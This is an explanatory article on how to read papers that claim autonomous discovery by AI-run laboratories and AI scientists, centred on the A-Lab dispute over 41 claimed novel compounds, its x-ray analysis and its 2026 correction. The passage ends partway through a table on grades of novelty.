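# Disputed claims of autonomous discovery by AI-run laboratories, and how to read the papers that make them

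## AI-run laboratories and the papers that announce them

In a self-driving laboratory, software chooses experiments, machines carry out at least some of them, and the software uses the results to choose the next ones. An AI scientist is a system built on language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. It proposes hypotheses, plans or analyses studies and often writes them up, with or without a physical laboratory. Since 2023, universities, national laboratories and AI companies have announced discoveries made with such systems, often adding that people gave little or no help. Other scientists have contested several of these announcements, and some of the claims have since been corrected or narrowed.

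Attempts to automate laboratory research predate language models. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, credits Jan Żytkow and colleagues with the first AI system to control laboratory equipment directly, in 1990. King's own group later built two robots, Adam and Eve. Adam studied yeast genetics. Its software represented competing hypotheses in logical form, chose experiments to distinguish between them, ran those experiments with laboratory robots and revised the probability of each hypothesis. Eve, which followed in 2015, screened compounds for early-stage drug discovery and used each batch of results to choose the next. King regards Adam as the ancestor of today's AI scientists and Eve as the ancestor of self-driving laboratories. This account favors his own work, but the two robots did differ in purpose, since Adam's experiments tested rival explanations and Eve's searched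 for compounds that performed well.

### Inside a self-driving laboratory

*Toward self-driving laboratory 2.0 for chemistry and materials discovery* (Lee, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) divides an AI-run laboratory into automated instruments, an AI that designs the experiments, and orchestration software that schedules the machines and manages the data. A well-known example is A-Lab, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California. Before A-Lab's first paper, Berkeley Lab described it as having three robotic arms, eight furnaces and about 200 powdered ingredients in a 600-square-foot room, with a capacity of 100 to 200 samples a day. Software uses published papers to draw up a recipe for a target compound. Robots then mix the powders, heat them and scan the product with x-rays. If the target compound has not formed, the software adjusts the recipe and the robots try again.

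A self-driving laboratory uses software to choose experiments as well as robots to run them. Many other laboratories have machines that repeat a fixed procedure on thousands of samples, and cloud laboratories let outside scientists run such machines remotely. Canty, Bennett and colleagues, in *Democratization of autonomous chemical and materials research with self-driving labs*, distinguish self-driving labs from this kind of automation by how selectively the system picks its experiments and how far it can adapt its methods. Self-driving labs do this through a closed loop, in which experimental results go back to the software and it picks the next experiment without a person deciding. Canty and colleagues define "closed-loop" as meaning no human intervention, but add that restocking and maintenance often don't count as intervention.

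The choice of the next experiment is a calculation. The most widely adopted method, Lee and colleagues write, is Bayesian optimisation: the software builds a statistical model of how conditions affect the outcome and uses it to score the possible next experiments. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) gives a general form of the score:

$$a_t = \arg\max_{a \in A}\left[\,\mathbb{E}\,U(y,a) + \eta\, I(\omega; Y_a \mid D_t) - \lambda\,\mathrm{Cost}(a) - \kappa\,\mathrm{Risk}(a)\right]$$

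At step *t*, the software chooses the experiment with the highest score from the set *A* of permitted experiments. *U* measures how useful an outcome *y* would be, and the symbol before *U* averages that usefulness over the outcomes the model expects. *I* is the information that the experiment would add about the unknown facts, *ω*, given the data so far, *D*. The software subtracts the experiment's cost and risk, and the weights *η*, *λ* and *κ* set how much information, cost and risk count. When the result comes in, the software updates its probabilities by Bayes' rule and scores the options again. In present systems, people largely fix the permitted experiments and the measure of usefulness in advance, so even a loop that runs without interruption depends on those human choices.

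### AI scientists, with and without instruments

An AI scientist need not control any laboratory instruments. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026) describes The AI Scientist, a system that works on machine-learning research, where the experiments are themselves computer programs. It generates an idea, writes and runs the code, drafts a paper and passes the draft to an automated reviewer. In biomedicine, where experiments are physical, Google's Co-Scientist takes a research goal from a scientist and returns ranked hypotheses, which people then test at the bench, according to a comparison of such systems in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026).

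Some systems fit both definitions. In OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026), the language model GPT-5 designed batches of experiments, and robots at the cloud laboratory of Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company, ran them and returned the data. Wik's *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries* (2026) describes an updated version of Eve, at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, that combines language models with a closed-loop laboratory for research on yeast.

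Writers in the field disagree about what counts as an "AI Scientist". King would reserve the term for systems that join hypothesis, experiment, interpretation and revision, and he classes Co-Scientist as an "agentic" system. Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, uses the looser and more common sense, in which AI scientists generate hypotheses, propose experiments and analyse datasets. Readers therefore cannot tell from the label alone whether a machine did any bench work.

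### One turn of the research cycle

Research runs in a cycle of roughly eight steps: choose a question, form a hypothesis, design an experiment, carry it out, measure the outcome, interpret it, decide what to do next and, eventually, write up the results. As of 2026, software and robots commonly do much of the work in the middle steps, while people still choose the question and make the final judgement.

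*Position* (2026) reviews AI scientist systems and how they work within scientific teams. In those systems, people specify the research question at the start and evaluate the output at the end, however much the software does in between. Software may have a slightly larger role at A-Lab, where, according to Berkeley Lab, researchers "or their AI agents" select the target, the compound that the system should produce. The Chalmers team goes further and credits its system with identifying biological questions, though only about yeast.

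Language models now produce many hypotheses and experimental designs, but a design may be impossible to run even if it looks sensible. OpenAI and Ginkgo therefore used a program that checked GPT-5's designs and sent the robots only experiments that the equipment could physically perform.

Robots carry out the work where engineers have already adapted the instruments to the task. Measurement is usually automated too, as with x-ray scans at A-Lab and fluorescence readings at Ginkgo, but faults can still require a person. Sisson (2026), in *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed*, describes nights at A-Lab when a rack jams or an ingredient runs out. The work halts, and a graduate student gets an alert, checks the cameras and tries to solve the problem remotely. Some groups aim for "dark" laboratories that run unattended for long periods, but *Towards a new paradigm of scientific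 discovery with socialized artificial intelligence* (2026) rates these laboratories' ability to recover from faults as immature.

Software also makes the first interpretation of the data, but its reliability is uneven. Kosmos, an AI scientist, reads about 1,500 papers and writes about 42,000 lines of code in a twelve-hour run. According to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, experts who checked statements from selected Kosmos reports found that 85.5% of the data-analysis statements were accurate. Only 57.9% of the statements that synthesised findings were accurate, and those are the ones that end up in headlines.

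Closed loops, in which the software decides what comes next, are still uncommon. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey that codes 26 systems by the stages they automate, finds that many execute and analyse studies but few close the loop. Zitnik writes that in biomedicine the path from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis is "still often anecdotal". Even at A-Lab, where each result feeds the next experiment, Sisson reports that people set the direction of inquiry and decide what to test next. Writing up results is easier to automate, and The AI Scientist drafts its own in the style of a conference paper, but somebody still has to answer for the text. In *Autonomous scientific discovery* (2026), Guo, Di and colleagues expect people to remain central to framing problems, critical judgement and accountability.

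### Demonstration papers

Most of the disputed announcements are demonstration papers, meaning papers or company reports written mainly to show that a system can do something rather than to measure how often it does.

Such papers are a legitimate and useful part of science, because one well-documented success is enough to show that something can be done. For example, Berkeley Lab believed A-Lab was the first fully automated laboratory to start from inorganic powders, which are harder for machines to handle than liquids, which pumps and valves dispense easily. Its engineers had to adapt furnaces, robots and analysis tools to work together, and they built some equipment from scratch, including a shaker that removes the newly baked material. Other laboratories could learn from A-Lab that this kind of automation was feasible, regardless of what they thought of the compounds it produced.

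Unless the paper contains more evidence, a demonstration shows only that the approach is feasible, because the researchers choose a task that suits the machine and may also choose which run to publish. Lee and colleagues credit the first generation of self-driving laboratories with showing that closed-loop experiments can work, but fault it for staying within narrow domains. Canty and colleagues describe a circular problem in which striking demonstrations need wide funding, but few demonstrations are relevant enough to industry to attract it. This gives teams good reason to describe a narrow success in broad terms.

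### Six claims in one headline

A headline such as "AI lab discovers 41 new materials" combines several claims. The news release in which Berkeley Lab (2023) announced A-Lab's first results contains at least six, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

| Claim | In the A-Lab release | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| The product is what the authors state | The laboratory "successfully produced" 41 compounds | Measurements that identify each compound and rule out the alternatives |
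| It is new | The materials are "novel" | A search of databases and literature, with a stated standard of newness |
| The machine did it | "Minimal human input" over 17 days | A record of what people did before, during and after the run |
| It succeeds at a given rate | 41 of 58 attempts, or 71% | Every attempt, and a rule for counting success |
| It is faster than people | More than two materials a day, against months for one | The same task done by people or by a simpler method, with set-up time included |
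| It matters | Possible gains for batteries and solar cells | A measured useful property, or use by others |

Any of these claims can be false while others are true. A robot may make a powder whose identity nobody doubts, but a chemist may then find the same compound in an old journal, which means it wasn't new. A compound may be new and correctly identified even though a student had to step in three times to save the run. It may also be new, correctly identified and made without help, but have no use. Kristin Persson, who directs the Materials Project, the database that supplied A-Lab's targets, says in the same release that a material must also have the right properties, work within devices, scale up and be cheap enough, and that reaching the market takes a long time.

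The claims are not wholly independent, however. If 5 of the 41 compounds turned out to be something else, the success rate would fall from 71% to 62%, and the daily output would fall too. Identification therefore deserves attention first. Now that the journal has corrected the A-Lab paper, *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* would credit the laboratory with making target compounds, but not with a settled discovery of new materials.

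Claims also become broader as others report them. In February 2026 OpenAI and Ginkgo reported that GPT-5 and a robotic laboratory had cut the cost of making a protein by 40%. The measured result concerned the cost of one laboratory procedure, but Buntz (2026) pointed out in *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark* that *Nature* covered the work under a headline about whether robot laboratories would replace biologists.

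### The main announcements

- **29 November 2023:** Google DeepMind (2023) presented GNoME, a deep-learning tool whose output included 380,000 crystal structures that it predicted to be stable.
- **29 November 2023:** Berkeley Lab announced that A-Lab had made 41 new compounds in 17 days.
- **2024:** Lu and colleagues introduced The AI Scientist, which takes machine-learning research from idea to finished manuscript.
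- **2025:** Google presented Co-Scientist, and the non-profit laboratory FutureHouse presented Robin, two systems that propose biomedical hypotheses, including new uses for drugs.
- **5 February 2026:** OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks reported cheaper protein production from experiments that GPT-5 designed.
- **23 September 2026:** Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) credited the company's AI with a biological discovery made under "only high-level direction" from its scientists.

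### Who relies on these papers

Funders use demonstration papers to decide what to build. The US Department of Energy paid for part of A-Lab, and other agencies face similar choices. A funder who mistakes a narrow platform for a general one buys equipment that goes unused outside its niche. But if funders write off the field after a correction, no one else can pay for reliable tests of these systems.

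Errors from AI-run laboratories can spread to other researchers through shared data. Berkeley Lab planned for A-Lab's results to flow into repositories such as the Materials Project, which has more than 400,000 registered users, so data on a wrongly identified powder could end up in the calculations of people who have never heard of A-Lab. Chemists who ignore all papers on AI-run laboratories for that reason will keep doing by hand some work that a machine could do overnight.

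Forecasters estimating when laboratories will run without people often rely on other people's summaries. *Benchmarking Autonomy in Scientific Experiments* (2026) cites A-Lab as an example of full autonomy, with a loop that runs "entirely independent of human supervision". A forecaster who uses that description as a data point will conclude that full autonomy arrived in 2023, which is hard to reconcile with graduate students fixing the laboratory from bed. Counting every disputed paper as no progress would be just as wrong, since the robots did run experiments overnight.

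Reading these papers accurately matters most for people who assess whether AI could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon, because they need to know how much skill such a project would still require. OpenAI writes that its protein result may have implications for biosecurity, which it assesses under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks from its models. It also states that people had to oversee protocol improvements and reagent handling. Assessors who overlook that work will overestimate what an untrained person could do with the same model, and may put safeguards in the wrong place. But the model did improve a real laboratory procedure over six rounds of experiments, and assessors who look only at the human work may introduce safeguards too late.

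## Checking what was made: the A-Lab dispute

On 29 November 2023, *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) reported that A-Lab had made 41 novel compounds from a list of 58 targets in 17 days. Other chemists soon questioned whether the team had correctly identified the powders A-Lab produced. *Nature* published a correction on 19 January 2026. The corrected paper, retitled *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, claims 36 compounds from 57 targets and no longer calls them novel. Most of the dispute concerns how the laboratory's software interpreted x-ray measurements of its products.

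### From database to powder

The Materials Project, the database that supplied A-Lab's targets, lists crystals whose properties researchers have computed. The team began with entries marked "theoretical", meaning the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database (ICSD), the standard catalogue of measured crystals, had no matching entry. They kept compounds that calculations predicted to be stable or very nearly so, and compared them with a similar database from Google DeepMind. They left out radioactive, toxic and very rare elements, as well as any composition that appeared in a reference handbook or in a set of recipes that software had extracted from more than 24,000 papers. Calculations suggested that 146 of the 432 remaining candidates would survive in air, and the researchers chose 58 whose ingredients they could easily obtain.

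Each target then needed a recipe, meaning a set of ingredient powders and a furnace temperature. The team had trained a machine-learning model on 33,343 published procedures. The model proposed up to five recipes for each target, mostly by finding similar compounds in the literature and adapting their ingredients, much as a chemist would. For a magnesium nickel phosphate, for example, the model found a barium magnesium phosphate and replaced the barium ingredient with nickel oxide. A second model estimated the temperature.

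Robots did the bench work, although people loaded the ingredients before the run. One robotic arm weighed powders into a vial, where a mixer blended them with ethanol and small ceramic balls for nine minutes. Another arm carried the dried mixture to one of four furnaces, which held it at the chosen temperature for four hours. After the product cooled, a shaker ground it, and a third arm placed it in an x-ray machine for an eight-minute scan.

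### How x-rays identify a powder

The product of such a reaction may be the target, unreacted ingredients, some other compound or a mixture of all three, and these can look alike to the eye. A-Lab distinguished them by x-ray diffraction. The atoms in a crystal lie in regularly spaced layers, and x-rays that bounce off successive layers reinforce each other only at certain angles. A detector that sweeps through the angles therefore records a series of peaks. Bragg's law relates the angle of a peak to the spacing of the layers:

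$$\lambda = 2d\sin\theta$$

Here *λ* is the wavelength of the x-rays, *d* is the spacing between the layers, and *θ* is the angle between the x-rays and the layers. The positions of the peaks depend on the size and symmetry of the crystal's repeating unit, called the unit cell. Their heights depend on which atoms occupy which places in the cell.

Working out a material's atomic structure from the peaks in its diffraction pattern is harder than predicting the peaks from the structure. Scientists build a model of the material and check whether it would produce the pattern they measured, which VentureBeat's *AI meets materials science* compares to making animal shapes with hand shadows. Two different crystals can produce almost the same pattern, so a good match does not guarantee that the model is right.

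A-Lab used two programs for this task. One was a neural network that estimated which crystalline substances, or phases, a sample contained. The team had no measured patterns for the targets, so they trained the network on patterns simulated from computed structures. The program ran 100 slightly different copies of the network on each sample and took the most common answer.

The other program carried out Rietveld refinement, the usual method for checking such an answer. The analyst starts with a list of phases that might be present and calculates the full pattern that they would produce together. Software then adjusts the dimensions of the crystals, their proportions, the size of the grains and other quantities until the calculated curve lies as close as possible to the measured one. A common measure of the remaining misfit is

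$$R_{wp}=\sqrt{\frac{\sum_i w_i\,(y_i-c_i)^2}{\sum_i w_i\,y_i^2}}$$

where *y* is the measured intensity at each angle, *c* is the calculated intensity and *w* gives more weight to more precise measurements. At the end, the analyst has an estimate of how much of each phase the sample contains by weight. But refinement only adjusts the phases on the list. If the list omits a substance that is present, the software may stretch the others to cover for it, and the resulting proportions will be wrong.

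A crystallographer normally draws up the list, inspects the two curves and judges whether the result makes chemical sense. A-Lab instead used a program trained to reduce *R*<sub>wp</sub> in few steps. Szymanski and colleagues state in the supplement to the corrected paper that they trained it on eight scans of one compound, a lithium manganese oxide, and tested it on three samples of a simple two-part mixture. Many of A-Lab's targets had four or five elements and far more complicated patterns. When the automated fit was poor, people did the refinement by hand.

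### Learning from a failed recipe

If the target made up no more than half of the product, A-Lab used active learning to choose a new recipe based on earlier results. The algorithm is based on the assumption that solids usually react two at a time. It avoids recipes that pass through very stable intermediate compounds, because these leave little energy to drive the final step.

The calcium iron phosphate CaFe<sub>2</sub>P<sub>2</sub>O<sub>9</sub> shows the method at its best. Four recipes from the literature model, all at 1,100 °C, gave glassy samples with little of the target. At 800 °C the same ingredients turned into calcium phosphate and iron phosphate. According to the Materials Project's data, turning those two compounds into the target would release only 8 meV per atom (a meV is a thousandth of an electronvolt). The software proposed two new combinations of ingredients. One of them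 formed a different intermediate at 900 °C, which could release 77 meV per atom by reacting with calcium oxide. At 1,000 °C the product of this recipe was 75% target.

Active learning improved the yield of nine targets, including six that the first recipes had not produced at all. But in the corrected figures, 30 of the 36 successful targets came from literature-based recipes. Only 30% of the 353 recipes that A-Lab tried produced their target.

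### The first objections

In the original paper, Szymanski and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, nobody had previously reported making 52 of the 58 targets. The claim of 41 new compounds quickly drew objections from chemists on social media, according to Helix (2026), a science magazine at Northwestern University. One of them was Robert Palgrave, a materials chemist at University College London. VentureBeat reported that he also wrote to *Nature*, listing cases where the calculated patterns differed so much from the measured ones that he doubted the central claim.

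Leslie Schoop, a chemist at Princeton University, read Palgrave's posts and proposed a fuller analysis, according to Chemistry World (2024). The two groups published it in *PRX Energy* in March 2024 as *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024). They concluded that A-Lab had discovered no new materials. They examined 36 compounds that the A-Lab team had classed as full successes and found at least one of four errors in the analysis of 35.

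| Error | Meaning | Cases among the 36 | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very poor fit | The calculated pattern misses strong peaks, so it supports neither the identity nor the purity of the product | 18 | Ba<sub>2</sub>ZrSnO<sub>6</sub> |
| Changed structure | The structure fitted to the data differs from the one predicted | 8 | Mg<sub>3</sub>NiO<sub>4</sub> |
| No evidence of order | The prediction gives each metal its own sites, but the data do not show this and a known version has the metals mixed | 24 | MgTi<sub>2</sub>NiO<sub>6</sub> |
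| Already reported | The identification is right, but the compound is in the ICSD | 3 | MgTi<sub>4</sub>(PO<sub>4</sub>)<sub>6</sub>, in the literature since 1993 |

The counts add up to 53 because many of the 36 compounds had more than one error. Only CaFe<sub>2</sub>P<sub>2</sub>O<sub>9</sub>, which A-Lab had made through active learning, had none. But it was no longer new when the paper appeared, because mineralogists had reported it in 2023 as a natural mineral.

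The published fitted curve for Ba<sub>2</sub>ZrSnO<sub>6</sub>, a barium oxide with zirconium and tin, left several clear peaks unexplained. Leeman and colleagues accounted for all the obvious peaks with four known substances. Two were starting materials, which suggests that the reaction had not finished. The others were a barium tin oxide, at 44% of the weight, and a barium oxide with zirconium and tin mixed at random, at 21%. Even if the last counts as the target, its share is well below A-Lab's own threshold of half.

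A misfit score alone would not reveal this kind of problem. As Leeman and colleagues point out, slightly wrong peak shapes can raise the score as much as a missing peak does, but a missing peak may mean that the whole model is wrong. A tiny peak may also determine whether the model is right while hardly affecting the score. Training a program to lower the score does not train it to tell these cases apart.

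### Compositional disorder

The most common error concerned compositional disorder, in which two or more elements randomly occupy the same kind of site in a crystal instead of each having its own. Table salt and potassium chloride, for example, can form a single crystal in which sodium and potassium atoms are scattered over the same set of positions. Chemists call this a solid solution. Its proportions can vary continuously, so there is no obvious point where one material stops and another begins.

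Crystallographers describe a disordered site as, say, half sodium and half potassium. The usual quantum-mechanical calculations need a whole atom at each site, so the Materials Project represents every compound as ordered. There are ways to approximate disorder, but they have limitations and some require much more computation.

This difference between databases can make an old compound look new. The ICSD lists a lead antimony oxide that chemists described in 1985, in which iron atoms occupy some of the antimony sites at random. The Materials Project lists a compound with the same proportions of elements, but with iron and antimony on separate sites. Because that arrangement has no match in the ICSD, the Materials Project marks it "theoretical". A robot that heats the right ingredients may make the 1985 compound, while its software matches the product's diffraction pattern to the ordered version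 and records a success.

Leeman and colleagues found five lead antimony oxides of this type among A-Lab's successes, all relatives of Naples yellow, a pigment used in ancient Egypt. For each, they concluded that A-Lab had very probably made the disordered compound that chemists had described in 1985 or 1986. They judged that two thirds of the 36 compounds were probably known disordered materials.

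X-ray diffraction can sometimes show whether a compound is ordered. When elements separate onto their own sites, the unit cell often becomes larger or less symmetrical, which adds peaks or changes their heights. For a zinc nickel antimony oxide that A-Lab made only in part, the ordered structure should give a strong peak at 17.9°, but the measured pattern had none there. Tin and antimony, however, have almost the same number of electrons and scatter x-rays almost equally, so their order is very hard to detect. For a magnesium copper vanadium oxide, the peak that would indicate order lies at 9.3°, but A-Lab's scans began at 10°.

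Susan Latturner, a solid-state chemist at Florida State University who was not involved in either paper, told Chemistry World that many patterns from different A-Lab products were identical. In her view, A-Lab had made several variants of the same compound, and its software treated each as new because its composition differed. She thought the approach was better suited to molecular compounds, where a change in composition alters the structure in an obvious way.

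### A worked example: Mg<sub>3</sub>NiO<sub>4</sub>

The magnesium nickel oxide Mg<sub>3</sub>NiO<sub>4</sub> is simple enough to check by hand. Its ingredients, magnesium oxide (MgO) and nickel oxide (NiO), both have the cubic structure of table salt. The edge of the cube, called the lattice parameter, is 4.214 ångströms in MgO and 4.1718 in NiO (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre). The A-Lab team's structure file for their sample gives 4.2031.

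Vegard's law states that the lattice parameter of a solid solution changes roughly in a straight line with its composition. If *x* is the share of the metal atoms that are magnesium, then

$$a = x\,a_{\mathrm{MgO}} + (1-x)\,a_{\mathrm{NiO}}$$

and therefore

$$x = \frac{4.2031-4.1718}{4.2140-4.1718} = \frac{0.0313}{0.0422} \approx 0.74$$

Mg<sub>3</sub>NiO<sub>4</sub> has three magnesium atoms for each nickel atom, so magnesium makes up 0.75 of its metal atoms. The sample therefore has almost exactly the proportions that went into the crucible, as expected if the two oxides had dissolved completely in each other. Chemists have known for decades that these oxides do so, and the supplement to the corrected paper cites a 1992 study of crystals across most of the range from MgO to NiO.

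This result fits the recipe, but it cannot show whether the metals are ordered, because the lattice parameter depends mainly on how much of each metal is present. The evidence on order comes from a missing peak. In the crystal that the Materials Project predicted, nickel atoms sit at the corners of the cube and magnesium atoms at the centres of its faces. Layers with equal numbers of nickel and magnesium atoms therefore alternate with layers of magnesium alone, and the pattern repeats every 4.2 ångströms. For x-rays from a copper source, with a wavelength of 1.54 ångströms, Bragg's law gives

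$$\sin\theta = \frac{1.54}{2\times4.2031} \approx 0.183$$

so *θ* is about 10.6°. Diffraction charts use twice this angle, which puts the peak at 21.1°.

At that angle, the waves from neighbouring layers are exactly out of step. If nickel and magnesium are mixed at random, every layer scatters equally on average, so the waves cancel and no peak appears. In the ordered crystal, the layers with nickel scatter more strongly, because nickel has 28 electrons to magnesium's 12. The waves then do not fully cancel, and a peak remains. Leeman and colleagues found no such peak in the published data. The A-Lab team's own structure file also has the two metals sharing sites at random, although the paper presented the product as the ordered compound. Leeman and colleagues therefore identified the sample as a long-known solid solution, but allowed that another synthesis method might produce the ordered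 crystal.

A-Lab failed to make Mg<sub>3</sub>NiO<sub>4</sub>, so the compound was not among the 41 credited to the robots. The researchers obtained it only after regrinding the product by hand and heating it again. The example is evidence about how the team judged a product's identity, not about how well the robots worked.

### Ruling out known compounds first

Leeman and colleagues argue that anyone who claims a new material should first try to explain the data with known ones. Suppose a chemist heats the elements X, Y and Z, hoping to make XYZ. Before announcing it, the chemist should check whether XY, XZ, YZ, another known combination, leftover ingredients or contamination could produce the same data. If so, the chemist has not shown that XYZ was made, however well it fits the data.

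The same reasoning favours simpler crystal structures. A less symmetrical structure has more adjustable quantities, so it can often fit the data better even when it is wrong. The analyst should therefore choose a symmetrical, disordered structure over a less symmetrical, ordered one if the two fit about equally well.

An x-ray pattern alone may not be enough. Several chemical societies require authors who report a new material to measure which elements it contains as well as its structure. That measurement is reliable only if the sample is nearly pure, since in a mixture it averages over everything present. Leeman and colleagues therefore considered A-Lab's 50% purity threshold unusually low for solid-state chemistry. They also noted that seven of the 41 products fell below even that threshold, and that the A-Lab team had classed them as partial successes.

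The critics acknowledged that their own analysis was seriously limited because they did not have A-Lab's original measurements. They used software to read the data from the published plots, but it had trouble detecting the dots that marked the measured values. They therefore reconstructed the measurements by adding the calculated curve to the plotted difference between the measured and calculated values. They also lacked the settings of the x-ray machine. They described the resulting data as worse than the originals and did not claim that their fits were definitive. For some compounds, they proposed known substances that might match the peaks but did not carry out a full refinement.

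Leeman and colleagues' evidence is stronger against the claim of new materials than against the claim that A-Lab made its targets. A known compound that explains the X-ray diffraction pattern equally well is enough to defeat a claim of novelty, but it does not prove that the target was absent. For CaNi(PO<sub>3</sub>)<sub>4</sub>, a calcium nickel phosphate, the expected pattern is almost identical to that of a known nickel phosphate, so the scan cannot show whether any calcium entered the crystal. Leeman and colleagues found the evidence of correct synthesis convincing for only three of the 58 targets, a success rate of 5%. One of the three, Y<sub>3</sub>In<sub>2</sub>Ga<sub>3</sub>O<sub>12</sub>, had needed human help.

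### Ceder's reply

Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab project with Yan Zeng, answered Palgrave's first criticisms on LinkedIn in December 2023. According to Chemistry World, he supplied further data that he argued confirmed the compounds. He accepted that "a human can perform a higher-quality refinement", but wrote that the aim had been "to show what an autonomous laboratory can achieve". Ceder's group also argued that A-Lab could quickly show whether a compound could be made, and human chemists could then improve the synthesis.

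This reply makes sense for a demonstration paper, since software can be useful without matching an expert. But the paper's main result was a count of compounds, and the accuracy of that count depended on the refinements. Leeman and colleagues answered that an inadequate refinement does not prove a substance can be made. They also rejected the argument that the compounds were "new to the A-Lab", because the title and abstract had called the materials novel without that qualification.

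### The correction of January 2026

In *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues restated the claim of novelty in much the same terms that Leeman and colleagues had rejected. They wrote that the original claims "were subject to misinterpretation" and that they had meant the compounds were new to the prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science". They removed Zn<sub>2</sub>Cr<sub>3</sub>FeO<sub>8</sub>, a zinc chromium iron oxide, because they had mistakenly included it in the training data, so it was not new even to the platform.

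The authors had also reanalysed the x-ray patterns by hand. For each reported success, they looked for any known phase other than the target that could explain the peaks and compared the fits. They confirmed 36 of the 40 remaining compounds. For the other four, the target's pattern was too similar to those of known phases for x-rays alone to distinguish them. Reviewers assessed this work after the paper's publication.

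| Subject | November 2023 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Title | "accelerated synthesis of novel materials" | "accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials" |
| Main result | "41 novel compounds from a set of 58 targets" | "36 compounds from a set of 57 targets" |
| What AI-driven platforms are effective for | "autonomous materials discovery" | "autonomous materials synthesis" |
| Check for newness | "The novelty of each candidate material was verified" | "each candidate material was new to the A-Lab" |
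| Earlier reports | None known for 52 of the 58 targets | Reports of "the same or closely related compositions for many targets" |
| Disordered products | Count as successes, according to the Methods section | Count as successes, now also in the main text: "either an ordered or partially disordered version" |
| Purity | No general warning | "many of the samples contain prominent byproducts" |
| Recipes that gave their target | 37% of 355 | 30% of 353 |
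| Successes from literature-based recipes | 35 of 41 | 30 of 36 |
| Speed | ">2 new materials per day" | ">2 additional materials per day" |

In the first version, the authors said the targets were new to the lab because its recipe software had not seen them in training. In the same sentence, they also claimed that 52 targets had no previous synthesis reports. Readers who took this second claim to mean new to science read it correctly, so "misinterpretation" is a generous description.

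That claim was far out of line with the literature. In the new supplement, Szymanski and colleagues list earlier reports of the same or a related material for 44 of the 57 targets, and none for the other 13. A-Lab failed to make nine of those 13, so only four of the targets it originally reported making have no precedent in the list. Szymanski and colleagues also found that recipes adapted from the literature were more likely to succeed when the target was very similar to a known material, which may explain why there are so few.

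In 2023 the authors already counted a disordered product as a success if it kept the target's crystal structure and overall composition, but they stated this rule only in the Methods section. They now state it near the beginning and explain that the Materials Project cannot represent disorder. In the copy on PubMed Central, a public archive of research papers, an unrevised summary below the abstract still credits A-Lab with 41 novel compounds.

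### Two different sets of 36

Both sides use the number 36, but for different sets of compounds. Leeman and colleagues started with all 43 compounds claimed in the original paper, 41 made by the robots and two made with human help. They set aside the seven partial successes, which left 34 made by the robots and the two made with human help. The corrected paper starts with the robots' 41, including the partial successes, and removes one compound because it was in the training data and four because the results were inconclusive.

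Most, but not all, of the 36 compounds in the corrected total are therefore among the 36 that the critics rejected. Three of the critics' 36, Zn<sub>2</sub>Cr<sub>3</sub>FeO<sub>8</sub> and the two that people helped to make (including Mg<sub>3</sub>NiO<sub>4</sub>), are not in the corrected total, so the two sets share at most 33 compounds. They could share as few as 29, depending on how many of the four inconclusive compounds the team had first classed as full successes. The other three to seven compounds in the corrected total are ones that A-Lab had made only in part.

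### Where the dispute stands

The critics were right about novelty, as the authors concede in their correction. The critics were also right that A-Lab's automated analysis could not support the original count. The authors had to recheck every pattern by hand, and they now write that the software may not identify mixtures conclusively, though they consider it generally reliable for finding the main phase.

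The A-Lab team has a good case that the laboratory could make compounds. Its robots carried out hundreds of experiments with solid powders, and even the critics accepted one of the compounds that active learning produced after earlier attempts had failed. A reanalysis assessed by outside reviewers concluded that, in 36 cases, the measured pattern makes sense only if the target is present in ordered or disordered form. Latturner called the approach "worthy of high-level publication" even though she agreed with the criticism of the results.

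Much of the remaining disagreement is about whether a disordered product counts as the target. When the authors checked for known phases "other than the target", they treated a disordered version of the target as the target itself. The critics treat it as a different and usually well-known material. Two analysts could therefore agree on what is in a crucible but disagree on whether the synthesis succeeded.

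Whether a disordered product counts as a success depends on what the experiment is meant to test. It is a reasonable success if the aim is to see whether a robot can combine certain elements in the intended proportions and framework. It is much weaker evidence for a prediction, because the calculation concerned the stability of the ordered crystal. Disorder also matters in practice because it can change a material's magnetic, electrical and catalytic properties. The corrected paper still credits A-Lab with a high success rate "in validating predicted materials", which claims too much wherever the product was disordered.

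Some disagreements are about facts. Leeman and colleagues considered several fits too poor to support any conclusion, including those for complex phosphates, which had many possible alternatives. They argued that at least 40 of the 43 products could be explained without the predicted material. The A-Lab team now reports that most of its fits hold up. The team had the original data and the critics did not, which favours its reanalysis, but it was also checking its own claim. The corrected paper does not cite Leeman and colleagues, and they do not appear to have published a reply.

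Both groups reanalysed the same x-ray scans, and neither made the compounds again. Further analysis of those scans is unlikely to settle the hardest cases, such as whether calcium entered a nickel phosphate or whether tin and antimony occupy separate sites. Measuring the elements in individual grains under an electron microscope could show whether the phosphate contains calcium. Neutron diffraction can distinguish some elements that are almost indistinguishable with x-rays, so it could help determine whether the metals in other samples occupy separate sites.

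## Checking whether it was new: predicted materials and drug ideas

When the A-Lab team corrected their paper, they explained that "novel" had meant new to the laboratory's prediction software. That is the weakest of several standards of novelty, and authors often don't say which one they used. The same question arises for two AI tools that predict crystals, GNoME and MatterGen, and for two that propose biomedical ideas, Co-Scientist and Robin.

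### Five grades of novelty

| Grade | How to test it | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| New to the system | Search the training data, the prompt and any documents the system retrieved | The same result may appear there in another form |
| Absent from a database | Search by elements, proportions and structure as well as by exact formula | Databases have gaps and wrong labels |
| Absent from the literature | Search old papers, patents and reviews under every name the thing has had | Older work may use different terms or report the result in passing |
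| Unknown to specialists | Ask several people who work on that exact subject | They may have unpublished results, or consider the idea an obvious extension |
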